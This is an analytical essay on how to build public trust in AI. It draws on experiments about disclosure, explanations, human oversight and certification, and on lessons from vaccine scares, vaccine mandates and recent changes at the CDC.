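Health authorities that were open about a vaccine's drawbacks lost some acceptance but gained trust, whereas people who are open about using AI tend to lose trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted companies 18% less when their adverts disclosed the use of AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

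### Admitting to using AI

*The transparency dilemma*, the paper on these experiments, reports that trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though by less among people who like technology. It fell most when somebody else revealed the use of AI. Similarly, in the British trial of COVID-19 announcements, when conflicting evidence came out, people lost more trust in a government that had sounded certain.

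A professor who admits to grading with AI may seem lazy to students, whereas a ministry that admits to a vaccine's side effects is reporting a fault in someone else's product. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Only some of them saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the disclosure would trust the director less about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the disclosure made no difference.

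Those participants also found the director's way of working less typical, and thought him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that seeing the practice as unusual leads to the other two impressions. If so, the loss of trust should fade as using AI becomes normal. But they didn't vary the three impressions separately, so the order is uncertain. People also expect personal effort in a letter of dismissal, and might care much less about it in a delivery schedule.

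People also rate doctors lower for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults adverts for fictitious family doctors. The adverts differed only in what they said about AI, and people rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

| What the advert said | Trustworthiness | Willingness to book an appointment |
|---|---|---|
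| Nothing about AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| Doctor uses AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| Doctor uses AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Doctor uses AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

The drops were small, but even administrative AI, the category that best fits a note-taker, made people less keen to book. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a similar experiment with 1,030 people, compared doctors who said they used AI with doctors who said they never did. The penalty was larger among younger participants, which fits polls showing that young adults have become the most wary.

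Some doctors could gain by advertising that they avoid AI. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) described a "Doctor M" to 1,762 American adults and measured their intention to seek the doctor's help on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.63 when the description said that Doctor M didn't use AI, 0.50 when it didn't mention AI, 0.34 when it said the doctor used AI moderately and 0.30 when it said the use was extensive. Chen and Cui's main estimate treats the first two groups as one, so it overstates what a doctor would lose by disclosing AI use rather than not mentioning it.

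The experiment also used ChatGPT as its example of AI, and in June 2024 many people could reasonably have objected to a doctor using a general chatbot to diagnose them. The penalty was smaller among people who often used AI and, if anything, larger among those who said they knew a lot about it, so using AI and knowing about it may have opposite effects.

In the focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients generally said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some said it might improve. They were thinking of doctors they knew, whereas the experiments described strangers. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions.

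A better reply can more than make up for the penalty from an AI label. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) showed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system replies to imaginary patients' questions. Doctors wrote some of the replies and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the others. The researchers varied the label independently of who wrote the reply, so some labels were false. Satisfaction was 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale when AI wrote the reply, and 0.13 points lower when the label named AI instead of a doctor. An honestly labelled AI reply should therefore score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled human one.

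Cavalier and colleagues argue for disclosing AI use even when it lowers satisfaction, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. How much disclosure lowers satisfaction or trust may also depend on its form. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that not every disclosure of AI in news articles reduced readers' trust, but the study had only 40 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

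### Explaining how the AI works

People often call AI a "black box", meaning that nobody can see how it reaches a decision. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) showed that people also understand human doctors less well than they think. Participants rated how well they understood the way a dermatologist, or an algorithm, spots skin cancer in scans, then wrote out an explanation and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm, according to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020).

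The researchers then showed some participants a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm judges a mole. In one experiment, people who didn't see the diagram were 0.57 points less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor on a seven-point scale, and the diagram closed almost the whole gap. In another, it cut the gap from 1.08 points to 0.58. The diagram didn't make people less willing to see the doctor.

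They also tested explanations outside the laboratory, with Google adverts for a skin cancer app that appeared 14,013 times. One version said the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and 3.3% of people clicked on it. The other said the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour, and 6.4% clicked. Clicking on an advert is much easier than photographing a mole and acting on the result, and Google's advertising system may not have shown the two versions to the same kinds of people. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which people didn't know they were being studied.

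The result resembles the modest benefit of education in vaccine trials. But vaccine education usually includes evidence that the vaccine works, whereas the advert included no information about how often the algorithm is right, so the same wording could have been used for an app that missed half of all cancers.

Later research is less encouraging about explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. They also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped build a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Details of the calculations had little effect. The residents trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it rather than a company, which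 fits Goldenberg's view that trust depends on the institutions behind a product.

The kind of explanation also matters. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of what would have to change for the AI to decide differently. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that an income of $40,000 would have been enough, or that any income between $40,000 and $60,000 would have been. Only explanations that gave a range made people rely on the AI significantly more than they did without an explanation, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key information from participants.

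A more serious problem is that explanations can make people trust wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Links also made people follow right answers more often, though the effect was smaller, and made them follow wrong answers less often. People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

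*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people who used an AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." People may therefore have used the evidence because they already distrusted the AI.

### Keeping a person in charge

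Patients seem to mind AI less when a doctor clearly makes the decision. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. For some, the AI only highlighted features in images of the eye. For others, it also suggested a diagnosis, and these people trusted the doctor's decisions less (5.00 out of 7, against 5.37). Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

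A second experiment, with 570 people, replicated the result and varied when the doctor looked at the AI's suggestion. The AI's suggested diagnosis no longer reduced trust if the doctor examined the images and formed an opinion first. Participants' comments suggest this was because they worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. Having doctors examine the images first is a promising change for clinics because it addresses a real risk as well as patients' feelings about it.

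*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants on how people respond to AI. People responded less favourably to AI that acted largely on its own than to a human, by 0.28 standard deviations. When the AI's autonomy was limited, the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers and also found more trust in AI that supports health workers than in AI that replaces them.

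Vaccine programmes likewise did better when people dealt with a person instead of an automated tool. With both vaccines and AI, though, a human presence can reassure people without improving anything. A doctor who approves whatever the software suggests would reassure patients about as much as one who checks its suggestions, at least until patients learned that the doctor wasn't checking.

### Approval, certificates and proof of accuracy

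In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) tested whether official approval makes people more willing to use AI. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash, where a booth would photograph it and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Each person chose six times between two versions of the visit. The researchers randomly varied the features of each visit, including approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines and devices regulator, and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group.

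| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
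| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that above-specialist performance mattered nearly three times as much as FDA approval. That ratio depends on comparing an AI that outperforms specialists with one that is worse than an ordinary doctor, which few clinics would advertise. Moving from "as good as a specialist" to "better than a specialist" added 7.7 points, less than FDA approval did. For a system that already performs well, approval may persuade more people than a further gain in accuracy.

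A respected private certifier did as well as the government. But the survey ended on 1 January 2025, just before a new president took office and the parties' confidence in AI regulation reversed, so the FDA's name may now appeal to different people. Participants also reacted only to the words "FDA approved" or "certified", so a careless auditor with a respected name would have produced the same result. This is why an auditor's actual powers and independence matter.

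One finding conflicts with the disclosure experiments. People chose visits that used an AI trained on "a disproportionately white, male, and wealthy dataset" about as often as visits with no information about the data. They may have assumed the worst when the description didn't mention the data, or not realised that such data can make an AI less accurate for other patients. If they didn't realise this, disclosing the flaw would have met a legal duty without informing them of the risk.

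A doctor's endorsement also makes people more willing to choose AI. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), 47% of Americans chose an AI clinic over a human doctor. Hearing from their doctor that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, which would raise 47% to about 57%. In another version, the doctor recommended the AI clinic to all patients and a nurse had already confirmed that appointments were available. This multiplied the odds by 1.25, which would raise 47% to about 53%. This second version closely resembles the presumptive recommendations and reserved doses that raised vaccination, though participants in the experiment didn't have to attend an appointment.

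### Stories of what AI can do

A September 2026 poll suggests that good examples can win over sceptics. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the share of 1,522 American adults who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55% after Morning Consult showed them 65 positive examples of AI use. The most persuasive examples included systems that flagged veterans at risk, detected fraud, found early signs of pancreatic cancer on scans or warned of storms, and software credited with cutting sepsis deaths at a hospital. In all of these, AI protects people from a danger that exists without it, as a vaccine does.

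This poll was not a randomised experiment with a comparison group that read about something else, and anyone who has just read 65 success stories can guess which answer the pollster expects. The examples also left out failures. A resident may trust AI more after reading a success story about sepsis, but she learns nothing from it about the program that will assess her benefit claim.

Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes a randomised experiment in which 744 American adults read about advances in AI and 747 read about advances in the same fields that didn't involve AI. People trusted the AI advances much less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships. People's understanding of the advance, their view of its usefulness to society, and their feelings about it together accounted for 90% of the gap in medicine. The main factor there was a lack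 of excitement, whereas in linguistics it was fear.

The experiment doesn't show that reading about AI makes people trust it less, because every participant read about an advance of some kind. Some of the articles also differed in more than the use of AI. In linguistics, one group read about ChatGPT and the other about how babies learn language, a topic that gives readers little reason for distrust.

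A second analysis of experiments, described by MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. A campaign about AI reading cancer scans is therefore unlikely to make people more comfortable with AI in dating.

Warnings about AI have no close equivalent in the vaccine trials. Researchers frightened parents about measles to make them want the vaccine, but this sometimes made parents more worried about the vaccine. A warning about biased decisions or a future catastrophe is about AI itself, so it succeeds if it makes people more cautious. Researchers should therefore test whether such warnings make people wary only of dangerous uses or of AI in general.

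### What discussion can add

The messages so far go to people who are alone and can't reply. In a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts, and ask for their views before and after. The closest parallel in vaccine research is the British MMR trial that included a group discussion.

If participants change their opinions at such an event, researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the discussion, the briefing or that week's news caused the change. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing AI may also be more open-minded than their neighbours, who heard none of the arguments and so have no reason to change their minds. Participants who learn that a hospital never tested its software on patients like them ought to trust the software less, so a fall in trust wouldn't make the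 event a failure.

### Ratings are not choices

Most of these experiments measured what people said about imaginary situations. *Descriptive Statistics*, the detailed results behind Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, shows that only 67 of the 440 results measured behaviour and only 21 came from the field. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to humans. The gap was 0.14 for behaviour and 0.23 for everything else, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

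*Not all AI is created equal* reports in its abstract that resistance shrinks as experiments become more realistic. Its field results don't clearly support this. They showed a gap of 0.25, but with only 21 results, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.5. The vaccine trials are a reason for caution, since messages often changed intentions without changing uptake.

Resistance seems to have weakened over time, from 0.42 standard deviations in 2015–19 to 0.12 from 2020 on. The newest papers in the analysis date from 2023, when Pew found a sharp rise in concern about AI. Both findings can be true because the experiments mostly measured resistance to AI help with a particular task, while Pew asked about AI's growing role in daily life.

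Little of this evidence shows whether a message has a lasting effect. The Czech message about doctors' views still affected vaccination after nine months, but participants in the experiments on doctors who use AI gave their ratings straight after the description. The University of Arizona researchers don't yet know how long the public will penalise people for disclosing AI use, but they say disclosure may come to seem less suspect as AI spreads.

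### Trust that matches reliability

Even a message that reliably raised trust might do harm. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, describe a lawsuit by the families of two elderly patients against UnitedHealthcare, an American insurer. The families allege that the company denied necessary care using an AI tool that was wrong 90% of the time, and that the company knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If the allegations are true, a message that increased patients' trust in the tool would have led even fewer of them to challenge its mistakes.

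A short calculation shows when more trust helps. Suppose that an AI is right in a share *p* of cases, a person working alone is right in a share *q*, and the person follows the AI in a share *a* of cases, without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The share of cases the person gets right is then

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*.

Raising *a*, the share of cases in which a person follows the AI, improves the result only if the AI's accuracy, *p*, is greater than the person's accuracy alone, *q*. For example, if the person is right 60% of the time alone and the AI is right 80% of the time, following the AI in 80% of cases instead of 50% raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 76%. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same change lowers the share from 50% to 44%.

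Researchers have established that routine vaccines are safe and effective, but they haven't established the same for many AI systems. Messages about AI can more safely aim for trust that matches reliability than for more trust overall, so that people follow a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources had this effect, but explanations made people rely on the system more even when it was wrong.

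People may not like the messages that serve them best. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they "preferred and trusted the least". The paper recommends making users stop and answer a question, such as why the AI's suggestion might be wrong. That would suit a radiologist reading a scan, but a patient can't check the software case by case, so someone else has to test it and report the results honestly.

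Atf and Lewis use the term "trust enforcement" for presenting selected facts to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment" for giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. The 65 success stories in the September poll resemble trust enforcement. For trust empowerment, an oversight body could publish how often an AI makes serious mistakes, how often doctors make them without it, and for which patients it performs worst. Bracic and colleagues' results suggest that people would respond to such comparisons, so honest figures should raise or lower support depending on how well the system performs.

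Error rates won't sway people whose objection isn't about reliability, such as an illustrator who refuses on principle or residents fighting a data centre.

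## Vaccine programmes that lost or regained public trust

In April 2016 the government of the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne disease that can kill. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that children who had not had dengue before vaccination could become more seriously ill if they later caught it. The government suspended the programme, but more than 830,000 children had already received at least one dose.

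### A vaccine with a real fault

Most of those children stood to benefit. According to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, perhaps 80 to 85% of them had already had dengue, and the vaccine gave that group partial protection. The other 15 to 20%, roughly 125,000 to 166,000 children, had not, and nobody knew which ones they were. Some of the previously infected children were also bound to get severe dengue despite the vaccine, and the public and the news media widely blamed the vaccine for those cases too.

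Alarm over the dengue vaccine in the Philippines spread to other vaccines. Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, compared surveys from 2015 and 2018. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines in general are safe fell from 82% to 21%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are important fell from 93% to 32%. Vaccination rates also fell sharply, which *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of Filipino parents and carers, links to later outbreaks of measles and polio.

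The evidence that the Dengvaxia scare lowered vaccine confidence in the Philippines is the size and timing of the fall. The first survey took place before the programme began, when the country ranked among the ten most confident in the world, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. But no region escaped the scare to serve as a comparison, and three years passed between the surveys. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, which covers 149 countries, found that confidence also fell steeply in Indonesia over the same period, so such a fall can have other causes. The evidence that the scare reduced uptake is weaker still, because the health system was already short of staff and had trouble delivering vaccines across more than 7,000 islands, according to *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’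 recovery*.

By 2019 confidence had risen again, though not to its 2015 level.

An AI system could fail in much the same way. Suppose a program for spotting skin cancer works well for most patients but misses tumours on dark skin, and the company discovers this only after hospitals have used it for a year. A patient whose cancer it missed couldn't tell whether a doctor would have caught it, just as a Filipino mother couldn't tell whether her son's dengue would have been milder without the vaccine. People would probably blame the program for many cancers that doctors would also have missed.

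### A vaccination campaign run for spies

In March 2011 a doctor working for the CIA began offering hepatitis B vaccinations in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. The vaccine was sound, as far as anyone knows, but the campaign was a cover for gathering intelligence. The CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in the city and wanted DNA from the children inside. The health workers whom the doctor hired did not know this. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse in July. The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and they could now cite a real case of a vaccination campaign with a hidden purpose.

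Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the damage from survey records of 18,795 young children. They compared children born before and after the news, in districts where Islamist parties had won many votes in 2008 and districts where they had won few. Parents in the first kind of district were more likely to hear the Taliban's message and to believe it. The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

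effect = (change where Islamist support was high) − (change where it was low).

If vaccination fell by eight points in the first group and two in the second, the estimate would be six points. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national shortage of vaccine, cancels out.

For each standard deviation increase in support for Islamist parties, the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points. The fall was 5.4 points for measles and for the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine. Vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell by between 23% and 39% relative to those at the 10th percentile. The researchers counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the dose on a vaccination card, so the results don't depend on parents' memories.

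Several checks support the idea that parents turned vaccinators away. The two kinds of district had followed similar trends before the news, and the number of vaccination drives changed by a similar amount in both afterwards. The Taliban's killings of health workers began only in July 2012, at the end of the period studied. Vaccination also fell about three points more among girls than among boys, which makes sense if parents believed the sterilisation rumour, which was mostly about girls. Parents with a sick child also became less likely to consult a formal doctor, so the distrust had spread beyond vaccines.

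This is much stronger causal evidence than the Philippine surveys, but the method detects only differences between districts, so the estimate leaves out any effect the news had equally across all of them. It also can't fully separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda. The fall was concentrated in districts where many people didn't follow or trust the mainstream media, which suggests that the Taliban's version of the story did more harm than the newspaper's.

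The effect was weaker among children born after mid-2012. Around then, vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying books and videos of religious rulings in favour of vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this may explain the improvement, but they didn't test it. After the deans of twelve public health schools protested, the White House also announced that the CIA would stop using vaccination programmes as cover. That promise addressed a real reason for distrust, which a leaflet on vaccine safety could not have done.

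The closest AI equivalent would be a medical chatbot that secretly passed patients' conversations to the police. Once the public learned of it, people would find it harder to believe another company's truthful denial, or a regulator's denial of a wilder rumour.

### Japan, Denmark and Ireland

During the 2010s, several countries had scares about the HPV vaccine. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) collects case studies from experts who had worked on the vaccination programmes. In all seven countries, investigators found that the vaccine had not caused the illnesses or deaths that people blamed on it. The table gives the share of eligible girls in four of these countries who had received at least one dose.

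| Country | Before the scare | Lowest point | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | About 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% |
| Ireland | Above 85% | 55% (2016) | 73% |
| Colombia | Above 90% | 6% (2016) | 60% |
| Japan | 70–80% | Near 0% (2015) | 39% |

In March 2013 one of Japan's leading newspapers reported that a teenage girl had difficulty walking and doing sums after her HPV vaccination. Other papers followed, and a victims' group formed with the support of politicians, doctors and lawyers. In May the government's safety committee examined the cases and found no sign that the vaccine had caused them. In June the government suspended its recommendation anyway. Girls could still get the vaccine, but within a year fewer than 1% of them did.

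The committee nearly restored the recommendation that December, when it concluded that the symptoms were psychological. One headline read "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", and the backlash stopped the plan. The recommendation did not return until April 2022. Modelling studies estimate that the missed vaccinations will cause about 5,000 deaths from cervical cancer.

The suspension probably did more damage than the newspaper stories alone would have. Parents could reasonably take it as an admission of danger, though the committee had found none. But distrust did not cause all of the collapse in uptake. Under the recommendation, local authorities had sent families individual notices, and most stopped in 2013. Trials have shown that reminders matter even to people who want a vaccine.

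In Denmark the worst period began in March 2015, when a television documentary featured young women who believed the HPV vaccine had made them ill. Negative news articles rose from 140 in 2014 to 1,329 in 2015. The health agency, the Danish Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association ran a joint campaign in response from May 2017 to February 2019. It relied heavily on stories of women who had had cervical cancer or its early stages, and addressed parents who had postponed the vaccine as well as those deciding for the first time.

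HPV vaccine uptake in Ireland fell from 87% in the 2014–15 school year to 51% two years later, according to *A qualitative study of parental views of HPV vaccination in Ireland*. Parents' groups had spread claims of serious side effects on social media, which the health service did not yet use. In July 2017 the Irish Cancer Society launched an alliance of about three dozen health and welfare organisations. Laura Brennan, a young woman with cervical cancer, campaigned for the vaccine until she died in 2019.

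The Irish authorities also asked parents what they needed, and parents said they wanted more time. Schools now send a leaflet each April about a vaccine that children can have from September, and vaccination teams start later in the autumn than they used to. Because parents named doctors, nurses and science teachers as people they trusted, the authorities gave these groups fact sheets. A hospital could do much the same by telling patients about an AI note-taker months before introducing it and briefing the receptionists and nurses whom patients are likely to ask.

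*Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan*, a review of what Japan could learn from other countries, credits Denmark's recovery to a "swift and transparent" response. The dates don't support "swift", since Denmark's campaign began more than two years after the documentary and four years after the first hostile newspaper stories. Denmark and Ireland more likely fared better than Japan because their authorities recommended the vaccine throughout.

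It is also uncertain whether the campaigns caused the recoveries. Uptake was lowest in both countries in 2016, and the campaigns began in mid-2017, when the alarm may already have been fading. Ireland looks far better than Japan in the table mainly because its uptake never fell nearly as low. Ireland has regained somewhat over half of the uptake it lost, and Japan about half.

Unlike the Philippine scare, Japan's did not spread to other vaccines. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* reports generally high coverage of early childhood vaccines, including 95.9% for one that protects babies against a cause of meningitis. Japanese parents seem to have seen the HPV vaccine as a separate product, whereas many Filipinos came to doubt vaccines in general. After an AI system fails in public, distrust should spread further if people think of the system as "AI" than if they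 think of it as one company's program. Researchers could test this only if they had measured trust in several unrelated AI systems before the failure, as the Philippine researchers had for vaccines in 2015.

### When vaccination is compulsory

Requiring people to vaccinate, instead of persuading them, usually raises uptake. *Mandatory Vaccination in Europe* (Vaz et al., 2020) compared 29 countries and found measles vaccination 3.7 percentage points higher where it was compulsory. Those countries may differ in other ways, so a change within one place is more informative. In 2016, California stopped allowing parents to opt out of school vaccine requirements for personal beliefs. According to the state health department, the share of children starting kindergarten with all required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6% in a year.

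The new law was only partly responsible for the improvement, because Californian schools had also become stricter about admitting children who were behind on their vaccines. Medical exemptions rose from 0.2% to 0.7% of kindergartners within two years, presumably because some parents who could no longer cite their beliefs found a doctor to excuse their child instead.

During the pandemic, several governments required people to show a COVID-19 certificate to enter places such as restaurants, usually proving vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test. Mills and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The effect of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake*, estimated what would have happened without the rule by combining data from similar countries that didn't have one. Vaccinations rose in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, starting about 20 days before the rule took effect. There was no such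 rise in Germany, where uptake was already average, and the result was unclear in Denmark, where vaccines were still scarce. Certificates therefore seem to raise uptake when vaccines are plentiful and many people haven't got round to being vaccinated.

Compulsion can also make people less willing to do what they would have done freely, which economists call crowding out. Betsch and Böhm (2016), in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, asked 297 people to make two decisions about imaginary vaccines. The first vaccination was compulsory for some and voluntary for others, while the second was voluntary for everyone. Among people with a rather negative view of vaccination, compulsion caused anger and reduced uptake of the second vaccine by 39%, a response known as reactance.

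Schmelz and Bowles surveyed the same Germans in the first and second waves of the pandemic for *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism, social norms, and crowding out* (2021). People were more willing to get vaccinated if it was voluntary than if the law required it, and opposition to a legal requirement grew between the surveys. Acceptance was lower among people who distrusted public institutions. The question was hypothetical, though, and the experience of France and Italy suggests that many people who object to a rule will still obey it.

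Higher uptake and lower willingness can easily occur together. Suppose that a share *v* of people would get vaccinated voluntarily, that a requirement lowers this share to *w*, and that enforcement reaches a share *e* of those who are unwilling. Uptake under the requirement is then

*w* + *e* × (1 − *w*),

which is higher than the voluntary rate *v* as long as

*e* > (*v* − *w*) / (1 − *w*).

If compulsion cuts willingness from 70% to 60%, enforcement needs to reach only a quarter of the unwilling to bring uptake back to 70%. If it reaches three-quarters of them, uptake rises to 90%. A health minister would call that a success, even though 30% of the population would have been vaccinated against their will. If the requirement ended, the next voluntary campaign might reach only 60%. The damage would be worse where people distrust the government, because willingness would fall further.

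A requirement should therefore do the most good when people are willing but slow, the rule applies to everyone, and the authority won't soon need their cooperation on something it can't enforce. Familiarity probably helps too. American states have long required vaccines for school, and *One Year In*, a 2026 poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 77% of the public supported these requirements, including majorities in both parties.

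If AI follows the same pattern as vaccines, compulsion will raise compliance but make some opponents more resistant, more so where trust is low. Workplaces that require AI use are the obvious place to test this. Counting users won't be enough, since the formula gives high uptake even when willingness has fallen. Researchers would also need to see whether people keep using the tool once the requirement ends, or accept another AI tool that the same employer makes optional.

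### The CDC since 2025

The CDC, the main American public health agency, bases its vaccine recommendations on the advice of a committee of outside experts. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. TechTarget reports that their replacements are typically more sceptical of vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC announced that it would recommend routine childhood vaccination against 11 diseases instead of 17. It stopped recommending vaccines against flu, COVID-19 and hepatitis B, among others, for every child.

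Seven medical associations sued, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). In March a federal court temporarily blocked the changes, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) describes, and suspended Kennedy's appointments to the committee. President Trump responded in August with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and more time between them. At an appeal hearing in October, judges questioned the legal basis for suspending the appointments, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

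Trust in the CDC changed sharply over the same period. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports how Americans rated the agency's performance in Gallup polling. The Harvard and de Beaumont poll asked whether people trust the agency's health recommendations, and KFF asked whether they trust it for reliable information about vaccines.

| Question | Group | Earlier | Later |
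|---|---|---|---|
| CDC does an excellent or good job (Gallup) | All adults | 40% (2024) | 26% (September 2026) |
| | Democrats | 65% | 20% |
| | Republicans | 19% | 32% |
| Trust its health recommendations (Harvard and de Beaumont) | All adults | 77% (March 2025) | 50% (March–April 2026) |
| | Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| | Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| Trust it for vaccine information (KFF) | All adults | 63% (September 2023) | 47% (January 2026) |
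| | Democrats | 88% | 55% |
| | Republicans | 40% | 43% |

The polls differ on the level of trust because their questions and dates differed, but all of them show Democrats losing far more trust than Republicans gained. In Gallup's figures, Democrats' ratings of the CDC fell by 45 points and Republicans' rose by 13. Even after that rise, the share of Republicans who approved of the CDC's work was less than half its pre-pandemic level of 70%. Kennedy had predicted that the shorter vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard about the change, KFF found that 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more. Supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement were evenly divided.

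Some of this is party loyalty, which also reversed the parties' confidence in AI regulation when the president changed. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Trump was also president in 2019, when 64% of all adults rated the CDC well. Since 70% of Republicans did so, most Democrats must have too, even under a Republican president. The later changes to the agency's leadership and advice are therefore a more plausible cause of Democrats' distrust. That distrust may also be justified, because an agency can lose the experts who earned its reputation.

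Confidence in the vaccines themselves has held up much better. In January, 81% of adults were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children and 82% that the polio vaccine is, with at least eight in ten in each party. In October, KFF still found high confidence in many long-standing vaccines across the parties. These vaccines have been used for decades and family doctors support them, so parents don't have to rely on the CDC alone. A new AI system would have neither advantage, and people might well stop using it once they stopped trusting its regulator.

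KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) reports that falling childhood vaccination, more exemptions from school requirements and a major resurgence of measles have coincided with the new federal policy. Nobody has yet shown how much of the decline in vaccination the policy caused.

Other authorities have begun to offer alternatives to the CDC's vaccine guidance. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own schedule, and California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in 2025 to issue joint recommendations. Several north-eastern states have a similar arrangement. The public may be receptive, since 66% trusted their state health agency's recommendations in 2026 and 70% trusted their local agency's, compared with 50% for the CDC's. But trust in state and local agencies had also fallen, by more than ten points each in a year.

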